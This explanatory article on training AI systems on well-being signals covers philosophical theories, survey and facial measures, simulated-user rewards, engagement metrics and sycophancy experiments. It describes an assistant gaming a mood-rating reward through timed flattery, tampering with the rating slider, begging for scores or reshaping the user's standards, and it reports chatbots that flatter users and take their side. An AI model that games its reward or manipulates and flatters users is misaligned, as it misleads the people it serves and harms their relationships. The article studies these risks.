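# Training AI systems on measures of human well-being: proxies, Goodhart's law and audits

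## Well-being, its measurements and reward training

Training an AI system on a measure of human well-being means adjusting it to raise a recorded quantity that people take as evidence of a life going well. The quantity may be a mood rating, a facial expression, a thumbs-up or an answer to a survey sent weeks later. Each is only a proxy for well-being, and a system can sometimes raise the measure while leaving the person no better off, or worse off. The relevant research comes from machine learning, the psychology of happiness, statistics and moral philosophy, where "well-being" does not always have the same meaning.

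Developers already train on signals of roughly this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one source of reward in an update to the model behind ChatGPT. Some researchers want to aim at well-being more directly. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that providers of large language models should offer an optional mode optimised for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose human flourishing as a technical target for AI research, alongside preventing harm.

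### What is good for a person

Philosophers use "well-being" (W for short) to mean how well a person's life is going for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral value with the example of a charitable gift. Giving may be morally good, and good for the recipients, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. No instrument measures W directly. Philosophers also disagree about what W consists of, and their accounts fall into three standard groups.

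Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century utilitarian, thought the value of a pleasure depended on its duration and intensity. This suggests measuring well-being by asking people often how they feel and adding up their answers, so hedonism favours reports of momentary feeling. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. Hedonists have replies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing the view because of this one case. The case still matters for AI training, because people in the machine would get a perfect score on any measure based on reports of feeling.

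On a desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. Believing that the wanted thing has happened is not enough, so the would-be novelist on the experience machine does not benefit from merely believing the novel is written. Economists adopted this view partly because pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed and reveal preferences. Desire theories therefore favour signals drawn from choice, such as which of two answers a user prefers, what the user buys and whether the user comes back. Derek Parfit's addiction case shows the risk. A free, always available drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. If satisfying more desires simply makes a life better, you have reason to start taking it. Defenders answer by giving priority to desires about one's life as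 a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed, but both answers are hard to apply to a log of clicks.

Objective-list theorists hold that several things are good for people, such as friendship and knowledge, and that pleasure and satisfied desire are not the only goods. Critics call this elitist because it seems to imply that something can benefit people who neither enjoy it nor want it. One response is a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods count only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. These views favour measures with several parts and, in principle, the use of facts that do not depend on the person's own opinion, such as whether they still see any friends.

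Anderson and colleagues decline to commit to any single theory of well-being. They use "well-being" to mean how far an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes. This position is reasonable in a policy argument but harder to maintain in training, where someone has to choose the number that the system will be optimised to raise.

### Signals and instruments

A well-being signal (S) is any recorded quantity used as evidence of W. Each signal comes through a channel, a route of collection with its own instrument, reporter and sources of error.

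The most familiar signals are life evaluations, in which people judge their lives as a whole. *The Satisfaction With Life Scale* (Diener, Emmons and colleagues, 1985) introduced the classic instrument, which has five statements, including "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal". Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35, as a Harvard summary of the scale explains. It takes about a minute, according to the University of Illinois' *Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*. The scale is deliberately narrow and leaves out positive feeling and loneliness. It also fits none of the philosophical theories neatly. Comparing one's life with one's ideal looks more like reporting whether large desires have come true, though many psychologists treat contentment with one's life as roughly hedonist.

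Other instruments split well-being into parts. Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, based theirs on the psychologist Martin Seligman's five pillars: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. They cut a bank of more than 700 items down to 15 questions, three for each pillar, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight more questions cover topics such as loneliness, negative emotion and physical health. Seligman's list resembles an objective-list theory, but the Profiler is a questionnaire, so its relationships score measures how people feel about their relationships. Butler and Kern report a separate score for each pillar. A training process that needs a single reward would have to combine these scores, and whoever sets the weights would decide how much meaning makes up for a given loss of positive emotion.

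Affect, the psychological term for feelings over a short period, is a separate target of measurement. In experience sampling, a device prompts people several times a day to record how they feel at that moment. The National Research Council's *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013) reports that researchers often regard momentary methods as the gold standard for measuring experience, though they burden respondents heavily. The prompts can also change the feelings being measured. Scollon (2018), in *Non-Traditional Measures of Subjective Well-Being and Their Validity*, cites a two-week study in which depressed participants became less happy the more often they reported their emotions, while other participants became happier.

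A cheaper method is to ask about a whole day at once. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that sets statistical standards, includes a set of such questions in its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025). They ask how happy, worried, calm or sad people felt yesterday, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD considers this set unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, because it relies on individuals' unusual days averaging out across a population. An assistant that adapts to one user's daily answers cannot average across people in this way.

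Researchers can look for signs of well-being in people's faces and bodies without using a questionnaire. With the Facial Action Coding System, trained raters score visible facial movements, including those that distinguish a genuine smile from a posed one. Scollon describes a study of women's college yearbook photographs in which those who showed more positive emotion reported less negative emotion, even twenty years later. But a smile is not a simple measure of happiness. Some people smile in order to become happy, and in laboratory experiments smiling made those people feel worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* notes that people scowl only about a quarter of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not. Brain imaging has not supplied an alternative, because researchers have not yet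 agreed on a clear neural marker of happiness.

The remaining families, ratings of answers and user behaviour, are the ones AI companies collect most easily. A thumbs-up rates the AI's answer and bears on the user's life only indirectly. Behaviour includes return visits, session length and cancelled subscriptions. OpenAI states in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because people come back to something useful. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. Both statements can be true, and Parfit's addict would also come back every morning, so a visit count is ambiguous.

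### How a signal becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical score, called a reward, for what it does. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. OpenAI describes this as a late stage in making ChatGPT. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of data, fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses, and then apply reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

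People cannot score every reply that a model produces during training, so developers usually build a substitute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare candidate responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts human judgements. It usually gives each response a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater would prefer one to the other. Developers then train the original model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward is only indirectly related to anyone's well-being, because it predicts a rater's judgement of a reply, which may have taken less than a minute. Anderson and colleagues point out that such single-session comparisons are cheap to collect and easy to optimise, but the data rarely include effects that appear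 weeks later.

Coupling means making the reward depend on a well-being signal. It ranges from loose, where a thumbs-up adds a small bonus to the reward, to tight, where the signal is the entire reward.

### An assistant and its evening rating

A simple case of tight coupling will serve as the running example. A personal assistant talks with its user throughout the day. At nine each evening the user's phone shows the question "How was your mood today?" with a slider from 0 to 10, and the number the user picks is the assistant's reward for the day. The rating can be written as

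S = W + M + noise

where W is the user's well-being, put on the same ten-point scale, and M is whatever the assistant does to the rating by routes other than well-being. Noise covers everything else that moves the slider.

Suppose the assistant helps the user write to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the landlord repairs it. The user has a better evening, and the rating goes up because W went up. Suppose instead that the assistant sends a warm compliment at five to nine, just before the user rates the day. End-of-day ratings partly reflect people's mood at the moment of answering, as the National Research Council notes, and patients' ratings of a day's pain lean towards the last reading of that day. The compliment may give the user a few pleasant minutes, but it raises the rating of the whole day by more than those minutes justify, and the excess is M. An example of noise is the question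 happening to appear one evening just after a reminder about an unpaid bill. OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) advises survey designers to keep well-being questions away from questions about income for much the same reason, since what comes just before a question can affect the answer.

The equation is a simplification, since real effects need not simply add together and the slider stops at 10. Where W ends and M begins also depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist will count the pleasant minutes as a small but real gain, while an objective-list theorist may give them no weight. The time span matters too. The National Research Council cites a one-week study in which 30 to 50 per cent of all variation in people's daily ratings came from differences between days, and most of that variation seemed to reflect real events. That variation is useful for measuring how a user's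 day went, but much of it is noise when measuring how the user's life is going.

Even so, the equation shows where the trouble starts. Over many evenings the noise averages out, provided the assistant has no influence over it, and what remains is

average S = average W + average M.

Training acts only on the left-hand side, so a one-point rise in W from the boiler earns the same reward as a one-point rise in M from the compliment, and the compliment takes far less work. M can also be negative. An assistant that persuades its user to open a frightening bank statement may improve the user's life but lower that evening's rating, and training would then discourage such persuasion. Noise can also become part of M, as the timing of the bill reminder does if the assistant can choose when the question appears.

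The evening rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity optimised in place of the real goal. Gaming is any behaviour that raises the signal without a matching rise in well-being, and the compliment at five to nine is a mild instance. Gaming requires no intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever tended to come before high ratings. Tampering is gaming that acts on the instrument, the report or the person's standards of judgement. An assistant that moved the slider's starting position to 8 would be tampering with the instrument, and one that begged for a high score would be tampering with the report. One that convinced its user, over several months, that a day without disaster deserves a 9 would be tampering with the user's standards. This kind is probably the hardest to notice, since the user would give the 9 sincerely.

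Anyone relying on such a rating first needs to know whether S tracks W when no system is yet being trained to raise S. For daily mood, the evidence is fairly encouraging. The National Research Council cites findings that end-of-day ratings of pain and fatigue correlate well with averages of momentary reports. It also cites a study in which answers to questions about the previous day agreed at around 0.7 with a more careful reconstruction of that day. However, these findings compare one self-report with another, and they come from surveys in which no system was learning to obtain higher answers.

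Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it, gives reason to doubt that S still tracks W under optimisation. The ratings alone can't show whether it does, because they look the same whether W or M produced them. An auditor would have to establish that the assistant's actions move the rating only through well-being, a property with the working name "causal separation". No standard audit for it exists. The available designs come from causal incentive theory, the statistics of surrogate endpoints (stand-ins for the outcomes that matter in medical trials), measurement theory and research on reward models.

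## Ways to make an AI's reward depend on human well-being

The evening mood rating reaches the assistant a few hours after whatever caused it. Other signals arrive within a second, and some take months. In training, a fast signal is easy to trace to the action behind it, but a slow signal usually has more to do with how the person's life is going. None of the signals below has both advantages.

### Brain signals and faces

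The fastest signals come from the body. When people notice a mistake, the electrical activity in their brain dips briefly. Neuroscientists call this dip an error-related potential, and electrodes on the scalp can detect it through electroencephalography (EEG). In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) turned the dip into a reward signal for software that was learning simple grid games. Five volunteers in electrode caps silently watched the software make one move every 1.5 seconds, and a decoder used their EEG to label the moves that had struck them as mistakes. The researchers collected these labels in advance, from sample games, so that the volunteers didn't have to watch the whole of training. They used the labels to build an extra reward, and adding it to the game's own rare rewards made training 2.25 times faster.

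A decoder built for one of the games also worked on the others, though this may not hold more widely. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* that devices, experiments and stimuli vary so much that transferring a model from one EEG dataset to another remains an open problem. The larger limitation is that an error potential shows that a watcher noticed a bad move, not whether the watcher's life is going well.

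Facial expressions look like better evidence of how someone feels, and Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that machines should learn from them. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea with TAMER, a framework in which software learns entirely from a human trainer's approval and disapproval. Trainers normally give this feedback by pressing keys. They press a lot at first and then largely stop, so their facial expressions might supply the missing feedback. The researchers asked 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, to train a character in a Mario game while cameras recorded their faces. They told some visitors that their expressions would help train the character, but only the keypresses did, because reading faces live in that setting was too hard.

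The researchers then trained a neural network to guess from two seconds of video whether a trainer had just pressed the positive or the negative key. It was right 66 per cent of the time for ordinary trainers, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing. This rose to 78 per cent for trainers who thought their facial expressions counted and could also see how their character compared with other people's. The team then reran the training on recorded data, replacing each keypress with the network's guess. The guesses worked much better than random feedback only in this last group, and even there the character's score reached about 10, compared with about 20 when every guess was correct.

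The rise in accuracy is partly a problem for measuring well-being. People who believed their expressions counted exaggerated them, which made the expressions easier to read but also more like deliberate feedback, such as a thumbs-up.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to keep the reactions spontaneous. They told 17 participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research, and paid them in proportion to the earnings of a simulated taxi they watched. The taxi gained 6 points for a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. A network learned to infer from a participant's face and head movements which of these had just happened. The game was not part of the network's input, so the researchers could apply it to other tasks. In live sessions with ten new people, the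 taxi used only their faces to update its estimates of what to hit or avoid, and in nine of the sessions it did better than a taxi moving at random. The same approach put eight runs of a can-sorting robot in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

These are small tests, and the participants only watched. Cui and colleagues could teach the network what a grimace meant because they knew, at every moment, how much money the watcher had just won or lost. A developer who wants to train on well-being has no such record of W to calibrate against, and more data would not solve that problem. Cui and colleagues also warn that companies could use the method to read people's reactions to advertising or political messages without consent, and that people who know about it could fake their reactions.

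Some robots have had rewards that depend more closely on the person's own feelings. Li and colleagues describe a chess companion for children whose reward was the change in a child's measured mood after the robot tried to be supportive. They also describe a robot tutor that spent two months with 34 preschool children and whose reward combined how positive and how engaged each child's face looked. Both rewards cover only the moments just after the robot acts. Yin and colleagues propose to cover a longer period with a large collection of people's emotional experiences, recorded over time together with their beliefs, goals, actions and outcomes. Affective agents would then practise in simulated environments before interacting with people.

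### Emotion scores from simulated users

Simulation is already in use for chatbots, with a language model playing the user. In the system that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, built at the Chinese technology company Tencent, each simulated user has a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. After every reply from the chatbot, the simulator reasons in writing about how the reply would make this person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message. The conversation ends after at most ten turns, or earlier if the score falls to zero or the user's emotional goal is met. The reward is simply

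reward = final emotion score / 100.

Wang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 such scenarios. Its average score on a benchmark of emotional-support conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the benchmark in June 2025, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended in failure, with a score below 10, fell from 76 to 9 per cent. The model stayed roughly as good at mathematics and coding.

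These gains are large, but it is unclear what improved. The same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in training and in testing, so a chatbot that had learned to give replies that DeepSeek-V3 in particular scores as comforting would also score well. The results also depend heavily on how the simulator is set up. When the researchers made the simulated users more demanding and more reserved, the best model reached only 66.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that such users gave too little feedback to learn from. They call their rewards "verifiable", a term from training on mathematics, where a program can check an answer against the correct one. Anyone can inspect the simulator's reasoning, but the user is not real, so there is no correct emotion to check it against.

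The trained chatbots also praised and empathised far more. They still rarely gave advice, but the advice they gave now raised the score instead of lowering it. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. That may be true for someone who mainly wants to be heard, but a reward that stops at the end of the conversation can't reflect whether the user with the broken boiler got the heating back on.

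Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, paired emotion with a practical goal. Their chatbots help people to look up information and make bookings. At a given point in a conversation, the chatbot drafts several alternative replies. A simulated user reacts to each one, and the reaction counts as +1 if the emotion is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The reward for a reply, which they call the emotion advantage, is

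emotion advantage = (emotion after this reply − average emotion over all drafts) / standard deviation over all drafts.

Suppose that three of four drafts leave the user dissatisfied and one leaves the user neutral. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the neutral draft earns about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. The chatbot gets a strong reward for the best draft even though it doesn't make the user happy. If all the drafts produce the same emotion, the researchers discard them because they provide no training signal.

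In terms of the earlier equation, S = W + M + noise, this subtraction is useful because it removes whatever the drafts have in common, including the effect of a bad day the user was having before the conversation started. But it doesn't remove differences in M, so if one draft flatters the user and the others don't, the flattery counts fully in its favour.

Using two small language models, Llama and Phi, Feng and colleagues tested the emotion reward alone, a task-completion reward alone, and the two combined. They ran 3,000 simulated conversations for each version. Sentiment in the table is the user's average emotion on the scale from −1 to +1.

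| Reward in training | Task success (Llama) | Sentiment (Llama) | Task success (Phi) | Sentiment (Phi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of human operators only) | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Task success only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With Llama, training on the emotion reward alone made the simulated users happiest, but the chatbot performed worst at its task. It also left out or invented more details, with an error rate of 2.19 per cent instead of 1.50. With Phi, task success rose slightly. Feng and colleagues suspect that different models exploit the emotion reward in different ways. If so, developers cannot assume that a safe result on one model will carry over to another.

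Feng and colleagues also had paid volunteers talk to the chatbots and rate their own feelings afterward. The version trained on both rewards averaged 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for a version with no emotion training. This is encouraging, but the gap is small for just under 100 ratings per version, and the statistically significant result the researchers report is for a comparison with an older system. The volunteers also wrote much shorter and more businesslike messages than the simulated users did.

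It makes sense to train an AI with simulated users because they are inexpensive to run, can be used repeatedly and can't be harmed, but they have no well-being. The reward in these systems is a language model's prediction of what a person would report or express, so training uses neither W nor the person's actual reaction.

### Whether people come back

Behavioural data comes from real people and costs almost nothing to collect. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues showed that it works well as a training target. They trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from how people used a companion-chat app made by Chai Research. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. In trials with groups of 10,000 new users, the average conversation became up to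 70 per cent longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30 per cent.

This is stronger evidence about coupling than the laboratory studies provide, since it involved thousands of people who were free to leave. It is still weak evidence about well-being, because long conversations, like the daily visits of Parfit's addict, don't show whether the person is better off. Anderson and colleagues note that retention targets reward continued interaction even when less would be better for the user, and that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it.

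### Outcomes that arrive later

Anderson and colleagues want providers to follow up with consenting users days or weeks after a conversation and ask about things such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals. Providers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train models on them only once the measures had proved valid.

Their example is a user who keeps asking whether somebody's ambiguous romantic signals mean anything. Reassurance that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable the first time. But if the AI repeats it every few days for two months, it can delay the user's honest look at the situation, and raters who judge one reply at a time would never mark it down.

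Training on the later answer runs into the credit-assignment problem, which is working out which of many actions deserve credit or blame for a result. Suppose a user exchanges 200 messages with the assistant and two months later reports a regret of 8 out of 10. Training then has to use this one number to adjust 200 replies, most of which had nothing to do with it. The user's friends, job and health also affected the answer. With enough users these irrelevant influences average out, but that takes a great deal of data, and in the meantime training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. Anderson and colleagues set out three tiers of training signal, each more expensive than the last.

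The easiest way is to score single replies on a set of behavioural markers, such as whether a reply helps the user live with uncertainty instead of settling the question too early, invites them to consider the other person's point of view, or offers sympathy without endorsing their interpretation. Psychological research links such habits to well-being, but researchers would still have to check that chatbots which score well on them leave people better off. Until then, the markers are another proxy, and one that a chatbot could imitate fairly easily.

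A more expensive option is a value model, which predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will eventually turn out. Developers can use its predictions to give feedback after every reply instead of waiting for the follow-up. The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations and favor those that ended in greater clarity or less regret. This avoids having to work out which replies led to the outcome, but someone has to collect the outcomes over weeks or months before training can begin.

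The value model needs careful handling. If the developer simply paid the assistant its predicted outcome after every reply, the assistant could earn more by prolonging any conversation that looked promising. Anderson and colleagues point to a safer technique called potential-based shaping, which dates from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues. It pays for changes in the prediction. Writing Φ for the prediction in a given state of the conversation, the extra reward for a reply is

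extra reward = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. Φ is zero once the conversation is over, and the true outcome, when it arrives, counts as the reward for the last reply.

Take γ = 1 and a conversation of three replies. The value model first predicts an outcome of 5 out of 10, then 7 after the first reply and 4 after the second. Weeks after the third and final reply, the user reports a 3. The rewards for the three replies are +2, −3 and −1, so training penalizes the second reply most. The total is −2, which is the real outcome minus the first prediction. Now suppose the assistant had raised the prediction to 9 with its first reply and kept it there after the second, and the user had still reported a 3. The rewards would have been +4, 0 and −6, which also total −2. The intermediate predictions always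 cancel in the sum, so the assistant gains nothing overall by inflating them, and shaping changes when the feedback arrives without changing the best policy.

For the same reason, shaping cannot help a developer choose the right target. The 3 out of 10 in the example is the answer to a question the developer chose. If the question was whether the user is glad to have the assistant, and two months of reassurance have made the user very glad, shaping will help the assistant learn to reassure. Anderson and colleagues also say that the long-term objective has to come from elsewhere. They suggest training on several targets, including helpfulness, truthfulness and the user's own agency, with explicit limits on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement.

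### Objections to training on long-term outcomes

One objection is that this can't be done well because follow-up answers are sparse, noisy and prone to bias. Collecting them on a large scale may also lead a company to monitor its users' lives in ways they would not want. Anderson and colleagues accept that the measurement is difficult, but answer that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits the effects. They would make follow-ups optional, collect as little data as possible and protect privacy by design.

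This is a good reply to someone who thinks the present arrangement is neutral, but a weaker defence of the data. Users who stopped using the assistant because it made things worse may not answer a survey about it, and the less a company knows about its users, the harder it is to correct for the missing answers. The proposal does not resolve this trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

A more basic objection is paternalism. Any system trained to improve people's lives contains somebody's view of a good life, and a chatbot that challenges users can start bossing them around. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. When the coach disagrees, it should briefly explain why in terms of the user's stated goals, and the user should always be able to overrule it or switch it off.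 They concede that defaults, labels and interface design would still steer people, and say that someone should audit these too.

Letting people choose answers much of the objection, but it also makes the coaching less effective. A user who wants to hear again that the other person is just busy can switch from coach to concierge just when the coach would have been useful. Users who choose the coach also don't choose the outcome measure used to train it, which the provider will normally have fixed long before.

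Others would leave the model's training as it is and add safeguards to the product, such as a menu of roles or a prompt to take a break, because these are quicker to change than a training objective. Anderson and colleagues think such features help but would have to counteract the behavior of a model that has learned to please users.

### Making another's distress the agent's own

All the methods so far treat a person's state as a score given to the system from outside. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man have tried building concern for others into the system's own needs. They start from homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as temperature and energy within a range it can survive. Each of their agents has an energy level and a drive, D, which grows as the energy moves away from its ideal value. The agent's reward is the fall in D from one step to the next, so it is rewarded for relieving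 its own need.

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, began with a situation borrowed from experiments on capuchin monkeys. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Both run low on energy at random, and at each step the Possessor can either eat or pass food to the Partner. The episode ends if either of them goes without energy for ten steps. The researchers compared a Possessor that could observe the Partner's energy level with one whose own drive included the Partner's:

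D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner).

When the Possessor could only observe the Partner's hunger, it had complete information but no reason to act on it, so it rarely shared food and the episodes stayed short. With the drives coupled, it learned to pass food and kept both agents going. It passed food indiscriminately when it was coupled but could not observe, and mainly when the Partner needed it once it had both. The same difference appeared in two larger environments, including an open field where one agent learned to carry food to another that had run out of energy and could not move.

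An accurate emotion detector will not make an assistant helpful unless the reward depends on what it detects. An assistant that is rewarded for well-being but has poor information about the user may give everybody the same thing.

These agents had direct access to each other's true energy level, which no assistant has to a person's well-being. Yoshida and Man (2025) removed that access in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy level. The Possessor learned to infer energy levels from its own expressions, since it had access to both, and then applied the same inference to the Partner. Coupling to the inferred state still produced sharing. In one environment, the pair survived for about 2,800 steps on average when the Possessor both inferred the Partner's state and was coupled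 to it, and for about 340 when it only inferred it.

It worked because both agents used the same network to turn energy into expressions. People differ from one another in how they show what they feel, and they differ far more from software. All the partners were artificial agents with a single need, which food always met. They could not fake an expression, and the Possessor could change the Partner's expression only by changing its energy level. An assistant that talks to people has many ways to change what they express without changing how they feel.

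### Several targets instead of one score

The coupled drive combines two agents' welfare into one number, with a weight of 0.5 that the researchers chose. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and call their programme "positive alignment", object to doing this with people. They want AI systems to support physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, in proportions that vary between cultures and over a lifetime. They warn against systems that "treat well-being as a single objective to maximize", and say that users and communities should decide what a system pursues on their behalf.

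For training, they favour separate reward models for separate qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, and they would like future ones to represent conflicts between values, such as honesty and comfort. To measure success, they want long studies that combine what people report with what researchers observe, and that cover independence, skill and resilience as well as mood. Because such studies are slow, they also suggest quicker indicators, such as whether the system helps someone finish a task in a way that builds the skill to do it alone. By that standard, an assistant that writes a good letter to the landlord does better if it also leaves the user able to write the next one.

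As with the separate scores of the PERMA-Profiler, training would still have to trade these qualities off. If one reply would leave the user happier and another more capable, whatever method chooses between them acts as a combined score, even if it is unwritten. Feng and colleagues had to choose a weight to combine emotion with task success, and found that the right balance differed between language models. Developers can reduce this problem by setting a minimum for each quality instead of adding the scores together, but they still have to decide what the minimums should be.

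Laukkonen and colleagues would probably prefer to let users set the weights, in keeping with their view of who should decide. But if the assistant's reward depends on weights that users can revise, training may favour conversations that lead users to care most about whatever the assistant can most easily provide.

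## Where approval, mood and well-being come apart

A signal of well-being can be inaccurate even before anyone trains a system to raise it. Researchers have begun to measure this error, mostly by comparing how people rate a chatbot with what they do, feel or regret afterwards. The error has at least four sources, and training can add to it.

### Four gaps

The most familiar gap appears over time, when something pleases a person now but looks like a mistake a week later. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found users who had asked Claude to write a message to a romantic interest or a relative, sent it, and then came back with remarks such as "I should have listened to my intuition". The draft may well have seemed excellent at first. Judging too early can also make an experience look worse than it is. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an athlete who is in real discomfort during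 training and proud of it afterwards.

Automatic readings of mood have the same weakness. When people bring personal troubles to Claude, they often express more positive feelings as the conversation goes on. In Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), Anthropic researcher Miles McCain says the company cannot claim that these shifts are lasting benefits. Wang and colleagues used an emotion score at the end of a conversation as the reward, which would count such a shift in full even if it did not last.

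Wanting, the pull towards doing something, also differs from liking, the pleasure of doing it. Return visits and session length measure wanting rather than liking. The two usually go together, but not for Parfit's addict. A milder case is the person who opens a chatbot whenever work gets dull. In a survey of Claude users that Faisal (2026) describes in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 86 per cent called their use of AI a deliberate choice, but 38 per cent said they sometimes reached for it out of habit. Anderson and colleagues warn that a system that feeds addictive tendencies may reduce people's enjoyment over time. Visits could then rise while liking fell.

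A signal can also leave people out. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they kept someone waiting out of spite and asks whether that was fair. A reply that takes the user's side may earn a good rating, but the person who was kept waiting doesn't get to rate it. Better instruments will not fix this, because even a perfect measure of the user's well-being doesn't measure anyone else's. Anderson and colleagues point out that companies optimise almost entirely for individual users' satisfaction and look at effects on other people afterwards, if at all.

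The last gap arises when people rate their own lives. One cause is adaptation. After the landlord repairs the boiler, the user might rate their evenings at 8 for a week and then drift back to 6. The pleasure of a warm flat may have worn off, in which case a hedonist would call the 6 accurate. Or the user may enjoy the warmth as much as ever but now expect it and give an 8 only to something better, so the rating falls even though their life is no worse. We can't tell from the ratings alone which of these happened.

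People also use the same scale differently. Suppose Ana's and Ben's lives improve by the same amount. Ana, who keeps all her answers between 4 and 6, goes from 5 to 5.5, while Ben, who uses the whole scale, goes from 5 to 7. An assistant rewarded with the average rating would get four times as much reward for helping Ben, so if it could make only a limited effort, it would learn to favour users like him. Comparing each user's ratings only with that user's earlier ones corrects for a habit of answering high or low, but not for this difference in spread. A developer could divide each person's changes by how much that person's ratings normally vary. This works if Ana's and Ben's lives are equally eventful and they only describe them differently, but if Ben's life really has more ups and downs, it shrinks a real difference.

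### Experiments with flattering advice

The best experimental evidence on approval concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common it is. They put 11,587 questions and statements to 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed the user's actions or plans 49 per cent more often than people did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The vote had gone against the poster in all 2,000 cases, but the models took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

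These are not the newest models, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been falling across generations of its models. The experiments that followed depend less on the models' age because they test how people react to flattery. Cheng and colleagues ran three of them, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

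The table gives the estimated difference that the sycophantic version made, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feels in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Would come back for similar advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying how human the reply sounded (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
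| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Companies collect data like those in the two right-hand columns, and the sycophantic replies did better on both measures every time. People who had read or heard such replies were less willing to apologise or put things right. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those the chatbot had backed. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were much less likely to mention the other person.

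Trust ratings were no more reliable, because participants trusted the sycophantic replies more, by 6 to 9 per cent depending on the measure. They also trusted replies more when they believed a person had written them, but replies they believed an AI had written swayed them just as much. A low trust score therefore doesn't mean that a user is resisting the advice.

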